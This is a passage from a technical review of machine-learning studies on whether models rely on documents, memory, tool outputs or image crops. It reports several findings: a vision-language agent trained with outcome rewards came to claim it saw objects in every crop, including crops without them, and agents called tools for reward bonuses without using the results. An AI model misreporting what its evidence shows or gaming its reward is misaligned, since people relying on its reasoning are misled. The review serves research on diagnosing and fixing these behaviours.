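| Teacher sees the exact passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% |
| Forward KL, temperature 2 | 48.9% | 45.7% | 24.5% |
| Loss covers only the most uncertain quarter of positions | 43.8% | 36.9% | 38.2% |

A teacher given the exact passage doesn't have to find the evidence in a long paper, so its probabilities may depend more on that evidence. The student improved on both original and edited papers, so distillation can improve results on one without worsening them on the other. This method requires someone to mark the relevant passage for each training question.

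*Forward KL* reverses the comparison by averaging over the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. Suppose the teacher gives two answers 60% and 40%, while the student gives them 99% and 1%. Reverse KL is about 0.46 and forward KL about 1.18, so reverse KL penalizes the student much less for committing to one answer, which could help a remembered answer persist through training. Forward KL at a temperature of 2, which evens out both models' probabilities, avoided the loss on edited papers but also removed the gain on original ones.

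With the sparser signal in the last row, the student became less accurate on both kinds of paper and its bypass rate rose slightly, so a sparser signal isn't a remedy.

### Pairing two documents with one question

In Evidence-Paired OPD, Xu and colleagues trained the student on pairs of documents that support different answers to the same question, to stop it from succeeding without using the document it was given.

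Let $x^0$ and $x^1$ be the question with each document, and $a^0$ and $a^1$ the answers they support. The student's score for an answer, $s(a\mid x)$, is the average log-probability of its tokens. The method adds this loss to ordinary distillation on both documents:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\max\{0,\,m-s(a^0\mid x^0)+s(a^1\mid x^0)\}+\max\{0,\,m-s(a^1\mid x^1)+s(a^0\mid x^1)\}$$

The loss is 0 when, for each document, the model scores the answer that document supports at least $m$ higher than the other answer. The researchers set $m$ to 0.2, so the supported answer must be at least about 1.2 times as probable per token. A model that ignores the documents gives each answer the same score with either document, so it can't meet this condition for both.

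In the earlier log-odds example, memory contributes $u$ and the document contributes $v$. Pairing gives the two models different losses. If training also includes a document supporting the other answer, with equal weight and an ordinary cross-entropy loss, the average loss is about 1.07 for the model with $u=3$ and $v=1$ and 0.07 for the model with $u=1$ and $v=3$. For any fixed $v$, the loss is lowest at $u=0$, where memory favors neither answer.

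| Training | Right on original papers | Right on edited papers | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Distillation on both documents, no added loss | 52.1% | 38.5% | 27.2% |
| Imitating correct answers for both documents | 50.5% | 42.0% | 25.3% |
| Evidence-Paired OPD | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |

The method kept 85% of distillation's gain on original papers and recovered 66% of its loss on edited ones. The student was still less accurate on edited papers and more likely to keep an old answer than before distillation. Across both data sets and both student sizes, the method recovered 54% to 66% of the loss.

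On its own, seeing both documents reduced bypass but not the number of wrong answers on edited papers, so the student more often gave neither the old answer nor the new one. Directly imitating the right answers worked almost as well as the full method on edited papers, but improved results less on original ones.

Pairing also makes the data harder to prepare, because each edited paper has to support its new answer without leaving traces of the old one. The researchers kept the amount of training equal, so ordinary distillation used two separate examples for each pair in the new method.

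### Training a model to resist misleading documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Following documents more closely is harmful when they are wrong. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, a method for making models follow documents less closely. It extends GRPO to reward correct answers from memory even when the prompt contains a document.

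Ordinary GRPO has trouble teaching this, because it learns nothing from a group in which every answer follows a false document. Knowledgeable-R1 uses three modes to bring in answers from memory:

- **Memory:** the model answers the question without the document and learns from how these answers compare with each other.
- **Document:** the model answers the question with the document.
- **Memory despite the document:** the model generates nothing new. Training takes the answers from the first mode and raises or lowers their probability when the document is present.

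The method compares rewards in the second and third modes as one group. Suppose a document is false, all four answers that used it are wrong, and two of the four answers from memory are right. The group has a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The two right answers get an advantage of about +1.73, and the other six get −0.58. The model therefore learns to give the right answer with the document present, even though it generated that answer only from memory.

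The method also compares answers generated with the document against each other, so they can earn credit a second way when some are right and others wrong. It scales down the penalty for wrong answers in the third mode by a factor that it adjusts during training. In one experiment, the factor fell to 0.01, its lowest allowed value, within eight steps. Without this protection, the model might learn from the many accurate documents in training to stop using its memory altogether. Removing the adjustment lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 52.2% on one set of questions where memory was right and the document was wrong.

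The main tests used ConFiQA, which contains questions with accurate and deliberately false documents. Training used an equal mix of accurate and false documents. The results are simple averages over ConFiQA's three sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, accurate documents | Qwen2.5-7B, false documents | Llama3.1-8B, accurate documents | Llama3.1-8B, false documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, question only | 28.0% | 28.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% |
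| Untrained, with document | 68.8% | 10.9% | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| GRPO with documents | 78.3% | 24.2% | 80.1% | 38.8% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% | 78.0% | 47.0% |

Before training, false documents cut Qwen's accuracy from 28.0% to 10.9%. Knowledgeable-R1 scored 12.7 points higher than GRPO with false documents. The paper's headline gain of 22.89 points was measured only on questions the model could already answer from memory.

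The method did worse than GRPO on two of the three sets of accurate documents for each model, despite the claim in the abstract that it loses no performance on such documents. The researchers could close this gap by giving the second mode more weight, while keeping most of the advantage on false documents. When the documents contradicted one another, the method beat GRPO by one point on Qwen but trailed it by about three on Llama.

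Some of the gain comes from something other than trusting memory at the right time. Trained models given false documents did better than untrained models given no documents. On one set of questions where the untrained model's memory and the document were both wrong, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 22.6% correctly and GRPO answered 10.4%. The training may have improved recall, or taught the models to extract something useful from partly false documents.

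### When either source can be wrong

Researchers have used the same benchmark to train some models to follow documents and others to resist them. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds ConFiQA's counterfactual documents to its training data to make models rely more on retrieved text. Knowledgeable-R1 treats documents of this kind as misleading and rewards the model for resisting them. In both cases, the document contradicts what the model remembers, but the researchers count different answers as right.

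A sensible target depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose a question has two possible answers, memory supports one and the document supports the other. If memory is right with probability $p_m$ and the document with probability $p_d$, and their errors are independent, the odds in favor of the document's answer are

$$\frac{p_d\,(1-p_m)}{p_m\,(1-p_d)}$$

For the shop's price list, $p_d$ might be 0.95 and $p_m$ 0.7, which makes the document's answer 89% likely to be right. For the anonymous post about drug doses, $p_d$ might be 0.6 and $p_m$ 0.9, and the probability falls to 14%.

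Training only on counterfactual documents wouldn't teach a model to tell these cases apart, because in that data the document is always right and memory is always wrong. The model gives the document's answer a probability of $\sigma(v-u)$, so training can reduce the loss either by increasing $v$, the model's reliance on the document, or by making $u$ negative, so that the model avoids whatever answer it remembers. With $v=1$ and $u=-3$, the model gives the right answer 98% of the time on counterfactual documents, but only 12% of the time when an accurate document agrees with its memory.

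The 14-point fall on SQuAD in Goyal and colleagues' experiment fits this concern. They suggest that the added documents discouraged answers that match known facts, and most SQuAD answers match them. Mixing in accurate documents, as Evidence-Paired OPD does, removes the incentive to avoid answers that match memory. But it still teaches the model to follow every document, because the document's answer counts as correct in both halves of each pair.

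When training includes false documents, how much the model learns to rely on documents depends on how common the false ones are. Suppose the model can't tell whether the document or its memory is right when they disagree. Under cross-entropy, its best policy is to give the document's answer a probability equal to the share of these disagreements in which the document is right. Under an outcome reward, its best policy is always to follow whichever source is right more often, so documents that are right in 60% of disagreements would train the same behavior as documents that are right in 99%.

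How much a model should trust a document depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) found that asking for explanations or repeating information made models rely more on their context. This helped on tasks that needed only the context and hurt on tasks where the model should have relied on its own knowledge.

To learn when to trust a document, a model needs training examples in which something observable, such as the publisher, the date or agreement with other sources, predicts whether the document is right. Disagreement with memory is a poor signal by itself. A false report that a country has moved its capital contradicts the model's memory, but so does an accurate report of a move after pretraining.

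## Do models trained with tools use what the tools return?

A tool gives a model an input only when the model calls it. Vision-language models often miss small details in large photos, and *crop-and-zoom* tools let them examine parts of the image up close. The model writes the coordinates of a region, a program crops and enlarges it, and the model receives the result as a new image. The model can then request another crop or answer.

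The crop comes from the original image, so the two inputs are often redundant. If the model can read a street sign in the full photo, it earns the same reward whether or not it uses the crop.

### Three routes to an answer

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, distinguish three routes by which a model with a crop-and-zoom tool can reach an answer:

- **Directly:** the model answers from the question and the original image.
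- **Through the crop:** the model asks for a region, and what the crop shows affects the answer.
- **Through the call:** asking for a crop affects the answer whatever the crop shows. For example, a request to zoom in on a region could make the model more confident in a guess it had already made.

The study tested six models by intervening at three levels. At the policy level, it compared each model with and without its tool. At the trajectory level, it replaced every crop in a response with a crop of the same shape from a random part of the same image. At the step level, it replaced one crop and measured how the model's preference among the answers changed.

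The results below are for V*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details in large images. Each model could make at most 12 tool calls.

| Model | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, tool | Accuracy, wrong crops | Calls per question, normal | Calls per question, wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
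| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 | 9.1 |

DeepEyes made about one crop per question, and replacing those crops with wrong ones barely changed its accuracy. Thyme's accuracy also barely changed, but it made only about one call for every ten questions, so there were few crops to replace. The test therefore suggests that DeepEyes does not use its crops, but it provides little evidence about whether Thyme uses the few it gets.

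### Wrong crops and the call limit

Mini-o3 and the two Qwen3-VL models lost 48 to 64 points when given wrong crops. They often wrote in their reasoning that the crop didn't match the request, then requested another. Because every new crop was also wrong, 85% of Mini-o3's responses, 59% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 50% of Qwen3-VL-4B's reached the limit without an answer and counted as errors.

To separate this effect from the loss of useful evidence, Wang and colleagues repeated the test and made each model answer when it reached the limit.

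| Model | Loss with wrong crops | Loss when forced to answer | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.2 points | 16.8 points | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.7 points | 18.1 points | 70% |
| Mini-o3 | 64.2 points | 51.2 points | 20% |

The remaining loss is larger than the benefit of having the tool. With wrong crops and a forced answer, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.0%, 11 points lower than with no tool. The difference for Mini-o3 was 46 points. The wrong crops must therefore have misled or distracted these models as well as depriving them of useful detail.

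Black images lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score less, and it still reached 61.8% with them even without a forced answer. In one example, it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original photo. A plausible but irrelevant crop gave it less reason to go back to that photo. These models respond to what the tool returns, but a large drop in score from bad crops doesn't mean they needed good ones.

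### Visual Evidence Gain

The step-level test measures how much a single crop helps. Let $g$ be the probability the model gives to the correct option minus the probability it gives to the strongest wrong one. Wang and colleagues measure $g$ before the call, after the real crop and after a wrong crop, with the preceding text and the request held fixed. The *Visual Evidence Gain* of a call is

$$\mathrm{VEG}=(g_{\text{real}}-g_{\text{before}})-(g_{\text{wrong}}-g_{\text{before}})=g_{\text{real}}-g_{\text{wrong}}$$

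Suppose $g$ is 0.1 before a call, 0.7 after the real crop and 0.5 after a wrong one. The real crop raises $g$ by 0.6 and the wrong crop raises it by 0.4, so the Visual Evidence Gain is 0.2. Subtracting the wrong-crop increase removes the effect of the call itself.

These are the averages on V* for three of the models.

| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in $g$ with the real crop | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
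| Rise in $g$ with a wrong crop | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Visual Evidence Gain | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Calls made when $g$ was already above 0.95 | 37% | 21% | 64% |
| Visual Evidence Gain of all other calls | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

A wrong crop gave DeepEyes 87% of the benefit of a real one. This may be partly because the test makes the model choose an option before calling its tool. DeepEyes usually calls its tool before answering, so it may do unusually badly on that first choice.

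Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, calls its tool too often but doesn't generally ignore the result. In 64% of its calls, it was already nearly certain of the right answer, so the crop could add almost nothing. The crop made a large difference in the other calls.

Wang and colleagues put both problems in one category, "Calling Without Looking", which covers 73% of DeepEyes's responses and 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. Although the shares are similar, wrong crops had almost no effect on DeepEyes's accuracy and a very large effect on Qwen3-VL-8B's.

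They also find that most of the accuracy gained from tools comes from a minority of well-timed, informative calls. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 21% of responses contributed 7.6 points, slightly more than the tool's total benefit. This concentration partly follows from how they define the group, which includes a response only if at least one crop moved the model towards the correct answer.

### Problems that agents solve without their tools

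In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether tools let agents (models that can act through tools) solve problems they otherwise couldn't. They tested Thyme and DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes, both of which write and run code to edit images or calculate. They compared each agent with the same agent told not to write code, and with a separate model that saw the images but was trained without tool calls on questions from the same sources as DeepEyesV2's.

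At least one alternative also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved. These figures somewhat favor the alternatives, which had two chances to match each success. Thyme's figure also includes questions it answered without calling a tool. The researchers analyzed about 28,000 DeepEyesV2 responses that contained a call, but only 804 from Thyme.

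Comparing answers only on questions where the agent called a tool is more informative, because it shows whether the same agent was right with the tool and when told not to use it.

| Right with the tool? | Right without it? | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| No | No | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Yes | No | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| No | Yes | 9.4% | 4.0% |

For both agents, the tool corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. Some answers would change in each direction even if an agent answered the same questions twice, so the tool may account for only some of these changes.

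Guo and colleagues then tested the agent's code and its results separately, blanking out only the results in one condition and removing only the code in the other.

| DeepEyesV2 | V* | ChartQA (charts) | MathVerse (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and result | 82.2% | 88.1% | 52.2% |
| Code only | 83.8% | 87.1% | 48.0% |
| Result only | 81.7% | 80.2% | 40.2% |

DeepEyesV2 did better with its code but no result than with the result but no code. Writing the code may help even if no result is returned, because a program for a mathematics problem can contain most of the solution. A number may also be hard to interpret without the code that produced it. On MathVerse, removing the result still lowered the score by 4 points.

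### How DeepEyes learned to ignore its crops

In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained DeepEyes with its original code and data to see how this behavior develops. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ran GRPO for 80 steps, and tested the model every ten steps.

One test replaced the first crop in each response with one that either showed the object in question or came from a random part of the image that didn't contain it. Another model then judged whether the next piece of written reasoning claimed to see the object. Human annotators agreed with its judgments on 95.6% of a sample of replaced crops.

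| Test on V* | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Claims to see the object when the crop shows it | 75.4% | 100% |
| Claims to see the object when the crop doesn't show it | 51.7% | 100% |

At the start, the model was 24 percentage points more likely to report the object when it was in the crop. By the end, it always reported the object, so its description no longer indicated whether the object was in the crop. The retrained model scored 85.5% on V* with the tool, only 2.2 points more than without it.

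Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training questions that the model could answer without zooming. As the model got better at reading the full image, fewer questions needed the crop, and a correct answer earned the reward even if the description of the crop was false. This resembles the later stage of instruction tuning, when examples that a model can answer from memory begin to dominate.

The original DeepEyes reward also included a bonus for correct answers that came with a tool call, whether or not the call helped. This gave the model a reason to keep calling the tool but no direct reason to use the result. The retraining kept both the original questions and the original reward, so it can't separate their effects.

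The released version of DeepEyes gave or implied an answer in its reasoning before the first crop arrived on 88.0% of V* questions, and its final answer matched the early one in 95.2% of those cases. Pixel Reasoner also reported objects that weren't there in 56.9% of random crops, but it gave or implied an early answer on only 21.8% of questions. Early answers therefore can't fully explain false claims about crops.

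### Rewarding the right crop

One response is to reward models for cropping the right part of the image. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, found that when DeepEyes answered a V* question correctly, only 57% of its responses included a crop that showed the relevant object. For Pixel Reasoner the figure was 43%. They trained a new model, CodeV, with the reward

$$R=\lambda_{\text{acc}}\,r_{\text{acc}}+\lambda_{\text{tool}}\,r_{\text{tool}}$$

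where $r_{\text{acc}}$ scores the final answer and $r_{\text{tool}}$ is the average score of the tool's outputs. A separate model scores each output by whether it contains useful evidence for the question. The weight on the answer, $\lambda_{\text{acc}}$, is larger than the weight on the tool.

CodeV and DeepEyes had the same overall accuracy on V*, 84.8%, but CodeV cropped the relevant object more often. It both answered correctly and cropped the relevant object on 68.0% of all questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes.

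DeepEyes almost always reports the object, but when Zhao and colleagues gave CodeV crops centered on the object, it reported the object absent 87.9% of the time. When the crops lacked the object, CodeV reported it present in only 0.7% of them.

| Model | Denies a visible object | Claims to see an absent object | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
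| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |

A possible explanation is that the reward teaches CodeV where to zoom in but doesn't directly encourage it to use what the crop shows. The scoring model receives the question and the crop, but not what CodeV writes about the crop. If CodeV writes that it can't see an object that is visible in the crop, and then zooms in on it again, the second crop scores as well as the first.

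Hou and colleagues also replaced CodeV's crops with random ones. Its written reasoning changed in 82.7% of cases and its next action in 44.5%, but its final answer changed in only 8.9%. For DeepEyes, the figures were 5.2%, 0.5% and 5.2%. CodeV reacts to a bad crop, but its answers depend on the crops only slightly more than those of DeepEyes. Hou and colleagues nonetheless conclude that CodeV relies on its tool. They note that it often recovered by answering directly or reasoning in text, which is sensible when the original image is still available.

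Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, argue that the model also needs to be told whether a crop is useful. In a preliminary test, they had a 235-billion-parameter model judge each crop and passed its verdict and reasons to DeepEyes and Thyme without retraining them. Thyme improved on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 3.1 points, while DeepEyes improved on four and got worse on two. The large model's reasons may have included visual details that the smaller models had missed, so the gains don't show that the verdict alone was enough.

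In FaithEyes, the model judges its own crops under a separate prompt that contains only the question and the crop. If it judges a crop unhelpful, the crop is dropped and only the verdict goes back into the main reasoning. The reward for using the tool also scales with the share of calls it judges helpful. The researchers report accuracy comparable to that of earlier agents, with more relevant crops and less computation. Because the model's own verdicts affect its reward, it could learn to judge its crops leniently.

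### Training where the crop still helps

Zhao and colleagues' remedy is to change the questions. They generated about 13,000 questions on small objects in large images and stored the correct crop for each. During training, they repeatedly checked which questions the current model answered better with that crop. If $I$ is the full image, $V^+$ the correct crop and $q$ the question, they kept a question only if

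$$\mathrm{acc}(I,V^+,q)-\mathrm{acc}(I,q)\ge\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a minimum improvement. The model answered without tools in both conditions, so the comparison measured how useful the crop was and not how well the model could find it. During the training itself, the model received only the full image and had to request its own crops.

For example, if the model answers a question correctly 25% of the time from the full image and 75% of the time with the crop, the crop adds 50 percentage points. If later training raises accuracy from the full image to 75% as well, the crop no longer adds anything and the question drops out. About 23% of the questions checked over the 40 training steps passed.

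The method, FaithTwI, has three other parts. Before RL, the model imitated about 1,000 worked examples, some of which showed how to recognize that a crop had missed its target and try again. The RL data included unanswerable questions, made by hiding the relevant part of the image. The model also earned a bonus for answering correctly without the tool when it could already do so reliably. This bonus kept the model answering directly when it could, so its accuracy from the full image fairly measured what it could see.

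FaithTwI raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 78.5% to 90.1% on V* and from 67.9% to 77.3% on HR-Bench 8K, a benchmark of very high-resolution images. Without its tool, the trained model scored 71.5% on HR-Bench 8K, so the tool added about 6 points. At the start of RL, the tool lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

Removing parts of the method shows what each contributed.

| Version | Denies a visible object | Claims to see an absent object | Accuracy on HR-Bench 8K |
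|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.7% | 2.2% | 77.3% |
| No bonus for answering without the tool | 9.8% | 4.9% | 74.8% |
| No selection and no bonus | 8.9% | 7.4% | 71.9% |
| No unanswerable questions | 13.3% | 3.7% | 74.6% |
| No worked examples | 0.0% | 96.3% | 73.3% |

The worked examples improved the accuracy of the model's crop descriptions the most. A model trained on carefully selected questions but without worked examples claimed to see the object in 96.3% of the crops that lacked it, compared with 7.4% for a model trained with worked examples but without selection or the bonus. This weakens the claim that false descriptions come mainly from questions that don't require zooming.

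Selecting questions that need the crop had a clearer effect on accuracy. Together with the bonus, it added 5.4 points on HR-Bench 8K but made no difference on V*, where both versions scored 90.1%. Selection seems to make the tool more useful, but the model had to learn mainly from examples how to describe a crop accurately.

### Surface cues that trigger a search

Most of the evidence on text tools, such as web search and code, is about when models call a tool rather than whether they use the result. These are separate questions, because an agent can search needlessly and be misled by what it finds, or search at the right moment and ignore the answer. Testing whether a call was needed requires knowing whether the model could have answered without the tool, while testing whether the model uses the result requires changing what the tool returns.

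In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether irrelevant features of a prompt can trigger a tool call. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. In each run, they added one cue, such as a "reference" tag, to every factual question. They then tested the model on mathematics problems with and without the cue.

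| Cue on factual questions in training | Search rate on DeepMath, with cue | Without cue | Search rate on GSM8K, with cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label resembling a web index | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| An instruction on how to format the answer | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| A "reference" tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

The web-index label raised the search rate on GSM8K's school problems by 39 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, so someone checking only the final answers would hardly have noticed the extra searches. The formatting instruction lowered GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

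Code-related cues, such as a Python notebook header on the mathematics problems, had no comparable effect on the use of Python for factual questions. The researchers suggest that a model has to become good at using a tool before it can associate a cue with that tool. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

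That comparison changes the subject and the tool as well as the model's progress, so it can't isolate the effect of competence. The meaning of the cue also mattered. When Yang and colleagues attached the code-related cues to factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, the cues raised the search rate on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points. The model may learn to rely on a web-index label more easily because it already associates such labels with searching.

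The effect also depended on how reliably the cue matched factual questions. With the formatting instruction, the cue raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 points when the match was perfect and by 11.7 when it was 80%, but had no effect at 70%. Each result comes from one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

To prevent this behavior, the researchers had another model judge whether each call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary one. The cues then changed the search rate on mathematics problems by no more than 0.3 points, without a substantial drop in accuracy. But search is rarely useful for these problems, so the results don't show whether the agent would still search when it needed to.

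### Calling tools too often

Unnecessary calls are also common without an artificial cue. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on GSM8K. For each model, they labeled a question simple if the model answered it correctly without tools in at least four of eight attempts, and complex otherwise. They then tested the models again with tools available.

| Group of models | Calls per simple question | Calls per complex question | Accuracy on simple questions, no tools | Accuracy on simple questions, tools available |
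|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| Models trained with RL to use tools | 1.42 | 1.57 | 93.2% | 89.9% |
| Other open-weight models | 0.86 | 0.93 | 95.8% | 81.3% |

The models called tools almost as often on questions they could already answer as on questions they couldn't. On average, having tools also made them less accurate on the simple questions.

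The size of that fall is less certain. The researchers chose the simple questions using the same scores that serve as the baseline, so lucky attempts inflate the baseline. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 4.3 points, although it averaged only one tool call per ten questions. For the calls alone to explain that drop, roughly four in ten would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Some of the fall probably came from the change in the prompt.

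Zeng and colleagues identify two causes of tool overuse. The first is that models judge their own knowledge poorly. To correct this, the researchers used DPO with pairs of responses in which the preferred one reached the right answer with few tool calls and the rejected one used too many. In a model with 32 billion parameters, this reduced tool calls by 82.8% and raised accuracy by 3%.

The second cause is that the outcome reward doesn't penalize extra calls. Tool use rose by as much as 65% during training with such a reward. When the researchers also rewarded efficiency, unnecessary calls fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. This is stronger evidence about the reward's effect than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers changed the reward itself.

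Discouraging tool calls can make a model use the tool too little if the training questions don't require it. When Zhao and colleagues kept their bonus for answering without the tool but stopped selecting training questions, the model's tool use fell below 1% by step 24. That model scored 71.5% on HR-Bench 8K, compared with 77.3% for the model that had learned to zoom when needed.

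## Does hiding or altering an input shift reliance to another?

*Modality dropout* hides a whole input channel at random during training, so that the model can't always depend on it. Neverova, Wolf and colleagues introduced it in *ModDrop* (2015) for a network that recognizes gestures from video, depth images, body pose and sound. They wanted to stop the network from learning false connections between channels and to keep it working when a sensor fails. They first trained a separate part of the network on each channel, then trained the parts together, setting all of a channel's values to zero in some examples.

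Researchers have also used dropout to stop one channel from dominating. *Negative to Positive Co-learning with Aggressive Modality Dropout* (2025) gives the example of AV-HuBERT, a speech model that learns from sound and video. Whether dropout makes a model rely on the intended channel depends on which channel researchers hide during training.

### Two channels that both give the answer

Suppose a model predicts a number $y$ from an intended channel $x_1$ and an unintended channel $x_2$, both of which always equal $y$. The prediction is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and $y$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared error is $(1-w_1-w_2)^2$, so any two weights that add up to 1 give zero error.

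If training hides only the unintended channel, by setting it to 0 in a share $q$ of examples, the error becomes

$$(1-q)(1-w_1-w_2)^2+q(1-w_1)^2$$

The second term is 0 only if $w_1=1$, and the first term then requires $w_2=0$. Hiding the unintended channel therefore forces a choice.

If training instead hides each channel in a share $q$ of examples, but never both at once, the error is

$$(1-2q)(1-w_1-w_2)^2+q(1-w_1)^2+q(1-w_2)^2$$

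The best weights are now equal:

$$w_1=w_2=\frac{1-q}{2-3q}$$

At $q=0.25$, both weights are 0.6. The model predicts $0.6y$ when one channel is available and $1.2y$ when both are, a compromise between the two situations. If the intended channel is 1 and the other is −1, the prediction is 0. Neverova and colleagues derive a similar tendency for a one-layer network, in which dropout ties together the weights on correlated channels.

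A more flexible network can detect which channel is missing and answer perfectly from the other. Hiding each channel in turn therefore trains it to answer when either one is missing, but doesn't determine which it follows when the two disagree. Even with targeted hiding, such a network could still follow the unintended channel whenever it is present. But targeted hiding would make it learn to use the intended channel, and always using that channel would then be the simpler rule.

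Altering the content closes this loophole. Suppose training sometimes replaces $x_2$ with the value from another example, while the correct answer remains $x_1$. A model that follows $x_2$ then makes mistakes, and $x_2$ alone gives no sign of when it is wrong.

| Change during training | Best linear weights, $q=0.25$ | What a flexible network can do without error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any two that add up to 1 | Follow either channel |
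| Hide each channel in turn | 0.6 and 0.6 | Follow either channel, and switch when it is missing |
| Hide only the unintended channel | 1 and 0 | Follow the intended channel, or switch to it when the other is missing |
| Replace the unintended channel's content | 1 and 0 | Follow the intended channel only |

Designers can't hide every channel. They can't switch off a model's memory, and removing a question's wording removes the task. They can still make one channel conflict with another, as Evidence-Paired OPD does with its paired documents.

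### Hidden inputs and lucky guesses

Hiding the intended channel causes a further problem under an outcome reward, because training can then reinforce lucky guesses, as in blind training.

One remedy is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. A random guess among four options then earns $0.25-0.75\lambda$ on average, so declining is better if $\lambda$ is above 1/3. But if the model can guess right 90% of the time from the wording, declining is better only if $\lambda$ is above 9. Designers know which inputs they have hidden, so they can instead treat declining as the only right answer on those examples.

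*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) uses both ideas to train search agents, which write queries and read the returned passages. An ordinary reward for matching the correct answer had made Qwen2.5-7B decline to answer much less often. When the researchers deleted the passage containing the answer, the model declined 47% of the time before training and 3% to 14% of the time within 100 steps, across three runs.

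In EchoSpec, declining earns 1 if the evidence is missing and 0 if it is available. A right answer earns 1 if the agent has retrieved the evidence and less if it hasn't, and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. With the evidence retrieved, answering pays only if the model's chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Standard GRPO removes the effect of the wrong-answer penalty $\lambda$ in groups with no right answer. Suppose one of four responses to an answerable question declines and the other three are wrong. The rewards are 0, $-\lambda$, $-\lambda$ and $-\lambda$. GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so the advantages are +1.73 for declining and −0.58 for each wrong answer, whether $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 10. At $\lambda=0.1$, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 9%, but with standard GRPO it declined 61% to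 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Yang and colleagues fix this by subtracting the mean but not dividing by the standard deviation.

EchoSpec also alters what the agent finds by adding up to eight paraphrases of a false claim to the collection of passages in some training examples. In others, it adds the same text with the true answer, so the agent can't identify false claims by their style. Eight false copies overturned 58% to 73% of previously correct answers in models without this training and 29% to 31% in models with it. The method starts with worked examples of longer searches, so the new reward is only one possible cause of the improvement.

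Scoring only the final answer also did little to teach models when to decline questions about ambiguous images. In *HumblePRM* (2026), a vision-language model declined and cited unclear visual evidence in 48.7% of cases before training, 48.3% after training that scored only the final answer, and 61.6% after training that scored each reasoning step. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) lists six other RL methods that teach models to decline or ask for information when, for example, a premise is missing.

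Few studies test plain modality dropout in reinforcement learning or preference training. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) uses a similar method, but it keeps ordinary RL on clean images and uses images without the evidence as negative examples. Most direct comparisons come from supervised learning and from robots that learn by imitation.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

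A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Most of these models learn by imitation, and they usually rely more on vision than on language because the scene often reveals the instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, gives the same explanation but only hypothesizes about whether models ignore a redundant instruction entirely or give it less weight.

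*APT* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) tested several policies on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that includes tasks where the scene is familiar but the instruction names a different object. Two widely used models, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded on these tasks, and a newer model, π0.5, succeeded about 1% of the time.

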